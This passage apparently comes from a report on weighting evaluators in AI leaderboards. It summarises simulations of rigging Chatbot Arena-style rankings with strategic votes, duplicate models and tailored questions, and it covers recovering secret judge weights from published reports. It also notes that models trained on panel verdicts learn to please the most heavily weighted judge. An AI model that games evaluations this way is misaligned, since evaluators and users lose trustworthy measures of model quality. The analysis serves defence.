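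This kind of ranking was still vulnerable in late 2026. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 real votes on 55 models. Adding up to 10,000 strategic votes raised some models by as many as 20 places. Attackers could also raise a model by up to 15 places by adding copies of other models, or by asking questions that suited it and then voting honestly. Doing both raised one model by 45 places, but only nine models rose by more than ten.

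Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total votes on the leaderboard, so on Arena's text leaderboard, with over 5 million votes, the same gains might take up to 100,000. These results come from simulations, most of which assume attackers can tell the models apart.

Fleisig and colleagues tested a version of the rating formula that gives more influence to wins by highly ranked models. The largest gain from adding models fell from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. They also suggest giving each group of similar questions equal influence, so that nobody gains by asking hundreds of questions in one language. The organiser would then have to decide which questions belong together.

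Arena's voters don't have contribution weights, but their votes could affect the weights on other panels. Gao, Liu and colleagues used the Chatbot Arena ranking as their standard of human judgment. If an organiser weights AI judges by how well they agree with such a ranking, anyone who rigs the ranking also changes the judges' weights. This route is also only theoretical so far.

### Keeping the weights secret

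An organiser can withhold the weights so that developers don't know which evaluator to please. The closest experiment, in the study with Chatbot Arena's developers, simulated adding random noise to the published ratings. Attackers who used those ratings to imitate ordinary voters became easier to detect. But more noise also moved models further from their correct ranks, which makes the leaderboard less useful to everyone else.

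Withholding the weights does not keep them secret if the organiser publishes each evaluator's reports and the aggregate. On a panel of four, only three weights are unknown because all four add up to 1, and the reports and aggregates for three items are usually enough to solve for them. The organiser would have to withhold the reports as well, but then evaluators could not check whether their weights are fair. Numerai's True Contribution had the same problem.

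Secrecy also gives little protection when the developer trains the model on the panel's verdicts. Training still favours answers that please the evaluator with the most weight, even if nobody outside the organisation knows who that is.
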